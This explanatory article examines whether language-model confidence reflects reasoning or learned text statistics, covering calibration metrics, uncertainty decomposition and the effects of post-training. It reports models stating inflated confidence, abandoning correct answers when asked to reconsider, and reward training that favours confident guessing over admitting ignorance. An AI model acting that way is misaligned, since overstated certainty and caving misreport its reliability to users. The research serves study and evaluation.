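# Whether a language model's confidence reflects reasoning or its learned distribution, and what that means for evaluating uncertainty

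## Confidence, calibration and epistemic uncertainty in language models

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. There are several ways to assign its answer to a question a number between 0 and 1, called the model's confidence. Developers and users use these numbers to help decide which answers to pass on and which to check. Researchers disagree about what the numbers represent. Some take them to be statistics of the text distribution that the model learned in training, while others take them to be the result of some assessment of the particular answer. Each kind of confidence comes from a different stage of the process that turns a question into an answer, so the dispute is hard to follow without knowing how that process works.

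### From a question to an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the steps. The network turns each token of the question into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that tokens with similar uses get similar vectors. A stack of layers then updates every vector in the light of the others. From the last layer the network computes one score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

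$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. If two candidate tokens have logits 2 and 1, the leading token gets a probability of 0.73 at $T=1$, 0.88 at $T=0.5$ and 0.62 at $T=2$, so the same network can look more or less sure depending on a setting outside it. Keeling and Street suggest $T=1$, the usual value in training, as the least arbitrary choice. To write an answer, a program randomly picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

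The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which makes it a poor measure of confidence as it stands. Fifty tokens at 0.8 each multiply to about 0.000014, whether the answer is true or false. Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, count this length bias as a reason not to use the raw product for long answers, and many researchers take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. Wording causes a further problem. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three strings and one answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sort all possible replies by meaning and add up the probabilities within each group:

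$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(z)=a} p(z \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is a possible reply, and $B(z)$ is the answer that reply gives. The result, $\pi$, is the model's answer distribution.

A model learns these probabilities in training. Developers first adjust the network on a vast body of text, penalising it for giving a low probability to the token that came next. A network that has had only this training is a base model. Most models that people use have also gone through post-training, which consists of instruction tuning, on examples of requests with good replies, and reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, a stretch of text that works towards the answer before giving it. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes the usual recipe as training on many worked examples, followed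 by reinforcement learning that encourages long traces. A trace makes token probabilities harder to interpret, because after two pages of argument for "yes", the token "yes" may have a probability close to 1 even if another run of the same model would have produced an argument for "no".

### Three signals for one answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it replies "Canberra". In this invented example, the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.55 as the first token of the reply, "Sydney" 0.15 and "Melbourne" 0.02. The remaining 0.28 goes to openings such as "The" and "It", which lead to full sentences that answer Canberra (0.25) or Sydney (0.03). The answer distribution is therefore 0.80 for Canberra, 0.18 for Sydney and 0.02 for Melbourne. An outside observer can't see this distribution directly but can estimate it by asking the question ten times. Say eight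 replies mean Canberra and two mean Sydney. When asked how confident it is, the model writes "95%".

| Signal | How to obtain it | Value for "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read off the probability of the answer's token | 0.55 |
| Sampling agreement | Ask ten times and count the replies that mean the same | 0.80 |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | 0.95 |

The three measures differ because they measure different things. Token probability is low here because the model spreads its probability over several wordings. Sampling agreement ignores wording but is coarse, and with only ten samples, a count of seven or nine would not have been surprising. Stated confidence is itself generated text. The model gave some probability to each of "90", "95" and "100", and one was sampled, so a second request might produce a different figure.

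Real models show gaps of this kind, and larger ones. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) collects all three signals side by side on 1,000 questions per language. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same items, and 60 to 78 points above the share of right answers. One of its models, Gemma-3-4B, was right 16% of the time. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2025) tested models from 2024. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo put their confidence at 100 on every one of 250 logic questions and got about a third of them wrong.

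Each signal also depends on how it is measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and varied the text before them. The answers' average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Stated confidence also depends on the format in which it is requested. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a decision to answer or pass under a scoring rule. The correlations between the three formats ranged from –0.07 to 0.25.

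The scoring rule gave one point for a right answer, deducted two for a wrong one and gave none for a pass. At a confidence of $p$, answering earns $p - 2(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive whenever $p$ is above two thirds. A model that was 90% sure and acted on it would always answer. Yet the models passed 27% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. In these small models, stated confidence did not reliably determine whether they answered or passed.

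### Calibration, discrimination and how to score them

A confidence signal is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are correct, so that $P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$ for every value $c$. For example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration is a property of a signal over a set of questions, so a single answer cannot be calibrated, and a model can be well calibrated on trivia but poorly calibrated on algebra.

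To see how the usual scores work, suppose a model gives ten answers: five with confidence 0.9, of which four are right, and five with confidence 0.6, of which two are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the distance between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ the total. For the ten answers this is $0.5 \times |0.8-0.9| + 0.5 \times |0.4-0.6| = 0.15$. Zero is perfect.

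AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the two tie in 10. Ties count as half, so AUROC is $(12+5)/24 = 0.71$. Random confidences would score 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would score 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would change ECE but not AUROC.

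The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score for the ten answers is $(4 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.81 + 2 \times 0.16 + 3 \times 0.36)/10 = 0.225$. Lower is better, and the score rewards both calibration and discrimination. Ghosh and colleagues apply a result from weather forecasting to language models, which splits the score into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration error (0.025), resolution is the average squared difference between each bin's accuracy and overall accuracy (0.04), and uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right (0.24). Combining them gives the same score, $0.025 - 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225$.

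A confidence signal can be calibrated and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If a model gets six of ten answers right and assigns 0.6 confidence to all ten, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence can't be used to pick out the wrong answers. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, stated confidence tended toward this pattern after they rescaled it, which is why it had a better ECE than sampling agreement but a worse Brier score.

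Studies disagree on how to rank the signals. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, agreement among ten samples had about twice the resolution of stated confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found the reverse on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.956 and 0.937 in two model families, while agreement with three further samples reached only 0.765 and 0.790. However, three samples allow just four values of agreement, and the two models made only nine and eight errors, so the comparison depends on very few wrong answers. Still, in six of those seventeen errors, all the samples agreed with the wrong answer. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time, so measuring confidence by agreement will give the misconception the highest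 possible score.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Low confidence can have two different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the matter itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no further data or context would let a model predict heads with a better probability than 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more knowledge could remove it. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out a similar contrast in question answering, where a model's answers may vary because it lacks the knowledge to answer or because the question has several good answers. For example, a model asked for a prime number below 20 might output 7, 13 and 19 in three runs. Its sampling agreement would be low even though all three answers are correct.

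The standard way to separate the two uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a certain outcome zero. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states the decomposition as

$$H(y \mid x) = H(y \mid x, \theta) + I(y;\theta)$$

where $y$ is the prediction, $x$ the input and $\theta$ the parameters of the network, the numbers that training sets. The formula treats the parameters as uncertain too, as if several networks were equally good candidates after the same training. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each candidate (aleatoric), and $I$, the mutual information, is the part that comes from disagreement between candidates (epistemic).

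If two candidate models both give the coin a 50% chance of heads, their average prediction has one bit of entropy and so does each model's own prediction. The models don't disagree, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model is certain that the capital of Australia is Canberra and the other is certain that it is Sydney, the average again has one bit of entropy, but each model's own prediction has none, so the whole bit is epistemic. In practice there is usually only one network, and a 50–50 split from it looks the same in both cases. No one has a workable way to compute the epistemic part, $I$, for models of this size, so researchers use approximations.

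The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have a clear meaning only relative to a chosen description of the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance, so uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric would turn out to be epistemic.

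### Whether models "know what they know"

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were calibrated on question answering, and concluded fairly emphatically that they were not. The question in its present form goes back to a paper from the AI company Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied base models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities these models gave to the letters were well calibrated, and more so in larger models. The result depended on format, since replacing one option with "none of the above" damaged both accuracy and calibration.

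The researchers then had the models judge their own answers. After answering an open question, a model was shown its answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability it assigned to "true" was called P(True). Answers that scored above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general. The researchers also trained the model to predict, from the question alone, how often its own answers would be right, using 30 sampled answers per question. They called this measure P(IK), short for "I know". A predictor trained only on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia and 0.624 on school mathematics. P(IK) also responded sensibly to new information. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article was placed before the question.

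Kadavath and colleagues recognized that such a predictor may only have learned which questions are hard for any model. To test this, they compared two models of equal size with different training text on trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each model's P(IK), its predicted probability of knowing the answer, was higher on the questions it could answer itself, 0.463 against 0.408 for one and 0.477 against 0.409 for the other. So the scores reflected some knowledge specific to each model, but the difference was only about six points, and most of the score apparently came from general difficulty. They also found that models looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning, although a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this.

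### The distributional and the reasoning interpretation

According to the distributional interpretation, confidence is a statistical property of the distribution that the model learned. Højer, who states the view behind it most clearly, argues that a language model is a function from a context to probabilities for the next token, and that training makes those probabilities match the training text. Nothing in training enforces logic. Outputs can look reasoned because the text contained regular patterns of argument, which the function approximately reproduces. To measure how well it does so, he proposes rephrasing a prompt without changing its logic and seeing how far the probabilities shift. If a rewording of the Australian question moved Canberra from 0.80 to 0.60 and Sydney from 0.18 to 0.38, the shift would be 0.20 on his measure, while a system that drew the same conclusion from the same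 premises would show no shift. On this view, the 0.80 for Canberra reflects how text of this kind tends to continue. It can still be accurate, and there are reasons why training on next tokens should often make it calibrated.

On the reasoning interpretation, a model's confidence results from weighing considerations for and against its answer. The best support for this view concerns stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from neuroscience. In a first-order account, confidence is a readout of the same signal that produced the answer. In a second-order account, a separate computation evaluates the answer and draws partly on other signals. Only a second-order system can detect its own mistakes. If a model answered "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, a first-order readout would be high because it reflects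 the signal that produced that answer, whereas a separate evaluation could register that Australia's parliament is elsewhere. In Gemma 3 27B, internal states just after the answer accounted for much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities left unexplained. The model had written no reasoning trace, so any evaluation happened inside the network.

That is real evidence that stated confidence doesn't only repeat token probability. It is weaker evidence that models weigh their answers in any demanding sense, because a learned association between certain question-answer pairs and correctness would also add information. Pawitan and Holmes drew the opposite conclusion from their tests, that the models of the time had no "internally coherent sense of confidence", mainly because stated confidence was far too high and the wording of a prompt could change whether a model stuck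 to its answer. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) treats it as unsettled whether models assess themselves or reproduce the look of self-assessment from their training text.

The two interpretations may be partly compatible, since the distributional one can describe where confidence comes from and the reasoning one how the model computes it. A doctor's estimate that a patient has a 70% chance of recovery depends on the cases she has seen and read about, but she may still reach it by working through this patient's symptoms. Similarly, training on text could have produced a network that evaluates answers, if evaluating them helped it to predict. Højer would still object to calling this "reasoning", but the remaining disagreement would be about how the model processes a particular question, which experiments can investigate.

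### Trusting a particular answer

Where a model's confidence comes from hardly matters to someone who handles thousands of routine questions. If answers marked 80% have been right 80% of the time on similar questions, they can have a person check every answer marked below 80%, and the policy will work as long as the questions stay similar. That record is little help to someone with one unusual question, who needs to know whether the model's confidence would have been lower if something had been wrong with this answer. The confidence might show this if it reflects an evaluation of the answer, but would do so only by luck if it reflects how such sentences usually continue.

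People often test a model's confidence by asking it to think again, but Pawitan and Holmes show that the results can be misleading. On the logic questions, GPT-4-turbo dropped 98% of its wrong answers when told to reconsider, which would look like excellent self-correction to a user who already knew the answer was wrong. It also dropped 83% of its right answers, so a changed answer was very weak evidence that the first had been wrong. The few answers it kept were right 93% of the time, but a user could know this only from its record on many other questions.

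## How next-word training can produce calibrated confidence

The main argument for the distributional interpretation is that training on text tends to calibrate a model's confidence without any step in which the model assesses its answer. The training penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the base model gave it. The average penalty is the cross-entropy, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token given a probability of 0.7 has a penalty of 0.36 nats, and one given 0.3 has a penalty of 1.20 nats.

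### What a wrong confidence costs

Take a large set of questions on which a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.7, while the text continues with that answer only 60% of the time. If the text is accurate, the model's confidence is 70% and it is right 60% of the time. Its average loss on the choice between the leading answer and all others is

$$0.6 \times (-\ln 0.7) + 0.4 \times (-\ln 0.3) \approx 0.696 \text{ nats}$$

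If the probability were 0.6 on all these questions, the loss would be 0.673, the lowest possible with a single probability for the whole set. Lowering the probability further would raise the loss again, to 0.693 at a probability of 0.5.

The correction multiplies the probability of every reply that gives the leading answer by 0.643, then rescales all replies so that they sum to 1. The leading answer's probability falls from 0.7 to 0.45 while the other answers stay at 0.30, and rescaling then gives the leading answer 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. The relative probabilities of different wordings of the same answer don't change, nor do those of the other answers, so no other part of the loss changes. The model doesn't have to learn anything about individual questions, because it can keep all its wrong answers and only lower its confidence in them.

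Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a short piece of calculus. They take the group $A$ of all outputs whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, and compare the share of the model's own outputs that fall in the group, $\hat p(A)$, with the share of training texts that do, $p(A)$. They then multiply the probabilities of everything in the group by a factor $s$, rescale, and ask how the loss $L$ changes with $s$:

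$$\delta = \bigl|\hat p(A) - p(A)\bigr| = \left|\frac{d}{ds}L(\hat p_s)\right|_{s=1}$$

If the group consists of the leading answers in the example, $\delta$ is $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$. If the slope is not zero, some small change in $s$ would lower the loss. So a model that is flexible enough to make this rescaling and has trained until no small change lowers the loss should have $\delta$ close to zero.

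As Kalai and colleagues point out, this is a weak form of calibration because it uses only one threshold. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half, and is right 70% of the time on each half. Average confidence equals average accuracy, so $\delta$ is zero, but every confidence is off by 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.2. A model that gave every possible string the same probability would produce gibberish, yet its $\delta$ would also be zero.

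### Calibration and false statements

The argument grew out of earlier work on false statements. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) defined calibration for pieces of information instead of tokens, because trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated on words but still write mostly nonsense. Under their definition, a model is calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with probability $z$ make up, on average, a share $z$ of ordinary text.

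They then proved that a model calibrated in this way must state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if its training text contains none. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which a model cannot work out from any rule. Statisticians use the share of facts that occur exactly once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next fact will be new. By this estimate, a calibrated model must leave about that much probability for facts it hasn't seen. Because it cannot distinguish these facts from the far more numerous false alternatives, most of that probability goes to falsehoods. In Kalai and colleagues' example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

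In controlled simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once, as expected. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made calibration clearly worse and, in some cases, halved the false statements. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast one-off details with recurring regularities like grammar, for which errors are avoidable.

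So the pressure towards calibration does not push a model towards truth. Kalai and Vempala mention a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated despite announcing the yearly average chance of rain every day. A calibrated model may likewise be unable to identify which questions it lacks the knowledge to answer.

### When lower loss brings calibration

The rescaling argument assumes that the model can make the correction, but some models cannot. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example in which minimising cross-entropy makes calibration worse. Two equally common classes of points are spread evenly along a line, the first from –3 to 1 and the second from –1 to 3. Between –1 and 1, where the classes overlap, the true probability of the second class is 50%. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve, which cannot stay flat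 where the classes overlap and jump where the overlap ends. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy gives a point at 0.9 a probability of about 79% of belonging to the second class. A flat line at 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but its cross-entropy is higher.

Błasiok and colleagues replace "lowest possible loss" with a condition that is easier to meet. They prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when its expected loss can't be lowered by any fixed rule that changes its output according to the output's value, such as "replace 0.7 with 0.6". Such a predictor may still be far from the best one possible. They also prove an approximate version, which allows only smooth rules. For squared error, these rules can reduce the loss by at least the square of the calibration error. In the example of 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the correction lowers the squared error from 0.25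 to 0.24, a reduction of exactly $0.1^2$.

Logistic regression cannot adjust its own output, but a deep network can, because a few extra layers can compute almost any smooth rule. Błasiok and colleagues therefore suggest, as a heuristic, that a well-trained network will already include the improvements that such simple adjustments could bring.

Calibration depends on a model's loss on new data. Developers typically train language models on so much text that this loss stays close to the training loss. By contrast, an earlier generation of image classifiers trained on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly, so a low training loss no longer meant a low loss on new images, and their confidence was poorly calibrated.

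### From tokens to answers

These results are about predictors that output one probability for a yes-or-no question. A language model outputs probabilities for tokens, and its training objective doesn't refer to answers, so calibrated answers need a further explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple offer one that is partly proved and partly conjectured. They define the model's confidence as the probability of its most likely answer, and test whether this matches how often that answer is right.

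The part with a full proof, their Theorem 7, carries the condition of Błasiok and colleagues over to whole replies. An adjustment now takes the form

$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} e^{\tau}\, p(z \mid x) & \text{if reply } z \text{ gives the leading answer} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ may depend on the model's confidence but on nothing else about the question. In the example above, $\tau$ is –0.44 at a confidence of 0.7, which gives the factor 0.643. The theorem states that a model's answers are calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this form lowers its cross-entropy on that set.

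The proof uses the slope of the loss at $\tau = 0$, which, among questions with confidence $c$, equals $c$ minus the accuracy on those questions. If the two differ, a small adjustment in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the loss is a convex function of $\tau$, no adjustment of any size can lower it.

Theorem 7 holds for any way of grouping replies, even by number of letters, so it can't explain on its own why calibration should appear when replies are grouped by meaning. That depends on which adjustments training makes. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a base model ends training with no easily learned improvement left.

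*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives some theoretical support for the assumption. If a network's errors correlate with a quantity that a small network could compute, adding a multiple of that quantity to the output lowers the squared error, and the result is still a neural network, only slightly larger. This leads to a theorem that networks with close to the lowest loss for their size are calibrated within many groups of inputs at once. But practical training doesn't guarantee a loss close to the lowest, and the theorem covers only predictions of a single yes-or-no label.

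### Predicting the answer before writing it

The remaining question is when an adjustment to whole replies is easy for a model that writes one token at a time. In the invented example of Australia's capital, the answer distribution gave Canberra 0.80. Suppose that on questions like this one a confidence of 0.70 would be accurate. The model would have to change its very first token, and the right change for "The" depends on how the sentence will end. Each token's new probability works out as

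$$\tilde p(\text{token}) \propto p(\text{token})\,\bigl(1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\, g\bigr)$$

where $g$ is the probability that a reply which continues from this token will give the leading answer. For the token "Canberra" $g$ is 1, for "Sydney" it is 0, and for openings such as "The" and "It", where 0.25 of a combined 0.28 leads to Canberra, it is about 0.89. With $e^{\tau} = 0.583$, "Canberra" falls from 0.55 to 0.48, "Sydney" rises from 0.15 to 0.23, and the other openings fall slightly, from 0.28 to 0.26. The answer distribution then gives Canberra 0.70, as required.

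Everything in this formula is readily available to the network except $g$. A small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities from the original ones if it also receives the values of $g$ (Nakkiran and colleagues, Theorem 10). The theorem shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but not that training will find it.

Their overall claim, which they call heuristic, is that a base model's answers will be calibrated if the model can easily learn to predict its own answer distribution from the question alone. It does not need to be able to predict the right answer. If it is going to answer "Sydney" in 18% of its replies, it only needs some internal basis for predicting that 18% before it writes the first word.

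The claim covers only the leading answer, so it gives no reason to expect second-place answers with a share of 0.18 to be right 18% of the time. Calibrating every answer at once would require a family of adjustments too large to learn from a realistic amount of text. The claim also applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

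### The experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). They sampled 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1. The models answered in a single word or phrase, or in a full sentence. On the mathematics problems, they also answered after a chain of thought (a reasoning trace). The researchers then used simple text rules or a second language model to reduce each reply to its core answer.

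Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all cases, whether they replied in a word or in a sentence. If they were calibrated only on individual tokens, answering in sentences should have made their calibration worse, because it splits the probability of each answer among many wordings.

Calibration did not improve with capability in these models. Even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, although they got far fewer answers right than the large ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found better calibration in larger models, but on multiple-choice questions, where confidence is the probability of a letter. The lack of a trend in these models fits the loss argument, which requires only that a model can predict its own answers, however poor they are. If calibration depended on assessing each answer skillfully, the smallest models would probably be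 worse calibrated.

Previously calibrated base models unexpectedly became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most frequent answer was almost always right but often had only a modest majority or less. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of thought typically end in the right answer and the other 20 scatter among wrong ones. Confidence is then about 0.6, but the most frequent answer is right on nearly all questions. The 0.6 matches how often a single chain of thought is right, but it is too low as a confidence in the answer that a majority vote selects. Other studies of the effect of reasoning have used different measures of confidence, and their results vary.

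Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that chain of thought could break calibration, because a model that has to work through a problem usually cannot predict its final answer beforehand. To test this explanation, they added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable parameters, to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained it to produce each model's final answers to GSM8K problems directly from the question. For answers reached by chain of thought, the adapter had to match the distribution of final answers without the reasoning. The test needs no answer key because the targets are the model's own answers.

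The better the adapter could match the model's answer distribution, the better calibrated the model was. The evidence is modest because it comes from 15 points, all from one model family and one dataset. Prediction and calibration were both poor in the chain-of-thought runs and for the smallest model answering in sentences, so the correlation largely reflects the difference between answering directly and reasoning first. Something else about long replies could cause both the poor prediction and the poor calibration.

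### How post-training removes it

The loss argument applies only while a model trains on a loss that the true probabilities minimise. Reinforcement learning instead maximises expected reward. Suppose a model has narrowed a question to two answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance, and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it samples the answers in those proportions, its expected reward is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. If it always gives the first answer, its expected reward is 0.60. Training for reward therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 1, even though that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

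Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the problem persists because of this kind of grading, since developers generally measure accuracy and not calibration.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The study ran the tuned versions both with and without the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The first three columns of the table give the ECE of the probabilities the models gave the answer letters, and the last gives the ECE of the percentages the base models stated when asked.

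| Model | Base, letters | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template | Base, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised expected calibration error by 0.13. The conversational template added less than 0.03 to that error, so most of the loss of calibration came from the changed parameters.

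The last column shows a limit of the loss argument. Cross-entropy makes the probability of an answer match how often that answer appears. When the model writes a percentage, cross-entropy likewise makes the probability of that percentage match how often people write it in similar places. The percentage itself need not match the model's own accuracy, and in these base models it did not.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of calibration on 22,267 factual questions, measuring confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE rose from 0.018 in the base model to 0.262 in the tuned one. Across five pairs of base and tuned models, wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 were 10 to 35 times as common after tuning. Part of the rise in ECE came from lower accuracy, which fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in the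 tuned models.

Repeated sampling did not expose these errors well. When Huang and colleagues resampled each confident wrong answer ten times, the tuned models repeated the same error in 68% of cases. The spread of sampled answers separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51, barely above chance, in tuned ones. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and cut off the least probable tokens, which favours repetition, so the full answer distribution may contain somewhat more information than these results show.

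It is less clear which part of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version tuned on example replies, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour replies that people or other models preferred. This matches the prediction from the loss argument, but it covers only one family of models. In a Llama 3.1 family, Huang and colleagues found that tuning on examples already concentrated the probabilities on fewer answers. Preference training then widened the gap in probability between the top answer and the others, including when the top answer was wrong.

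Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning in the first version of their paper, but to instruction-tuning procedures in general in the conference version. Tuning on examples also uses cross-entropy, but on a much narrower body of text, so a model could match that text well and still lose its calibration on trivia. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also increases overconfidence.

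Huang and colleagues tested the training objective more directly. Standard DPO rewards widening the gap between the preferred and rejected replies without limit. When they capped that gap in Mistral-7B, confident errors fell by up to 35% compared with standard DPO, and performance on general reasoning benchmarks held up.

### How much the argument explains

The distributional interpretation explains calibration well in base models that answer directly. Its mechanism involves no reflection on the answer, yet it correctly predicts where calibration appears, even in very small models. It also predicts two ways of losing calibration, and experiments found both. A well-calibrated answer distribution is therefore poor evidence that a model has reflected on its answer.

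The mechanism requires more than a table of which word tends to follow which. To adjust the probability of "The" correctly, the network needs information about an answer that comes several words later. But predicting an answer is different from judging it. A model could predict that it will answer "Sydney" in 18% of its replies without representing any evidence against Sydney.

The argument also doesn't show how the network arrives at any particular confidence, because calibration is a property of averages. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.7 to its leading answer on two equally common kinds of question, and is right 90% of the time on one kind and 50% on the other. It is calibrated, and no adjustment based only on its confidence can reduce its loss of 0.611 nats. A model that distinguished the two kinds and assigned 0.9 and 0.5 would also be calibrated, but its loss would be 0.509 nats.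 That reduction of about 0.10 nats is more than four times the reduction from correcting 70% to 60%.

Cross-entropy thus favours any internal process that separates answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. Such a process could check an answer against other facts, or it could recall how often a city's name occurs near the word "capital". If both produced the same probabilities, they would have the same loss and the same calibration.

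## Why calibrated confidence need not show what a model does not know

Suppose a model answers 50 chemistry questions and 50 law questions, and gives every answer a confidence of 70%. It gets all the chemistry questions right but only 20 of the law questions. The model is calibrated, since 70 of its 100 answers are right, but a user can't tell from its confidence that the chemistry answers are all correct and most of the law answers are wrong. Recalibration can't fix this, because it would only replace 70% with another number for every answer.

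### The grouping problem

Treating the two subjects alike worsens the model's Brier score. With 70% confidence in every answer, the score is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. With 100% confidence in chemistry answers and 40% in law answers, the score would be 0 for chemistry and 0.24 for law, or 0.12 overall. The difference of 0.09 is the grouping loss, the increase in the score from giving the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right. It equals the variance of those chances, which here lie 0.3 above and 0.3 below the average.

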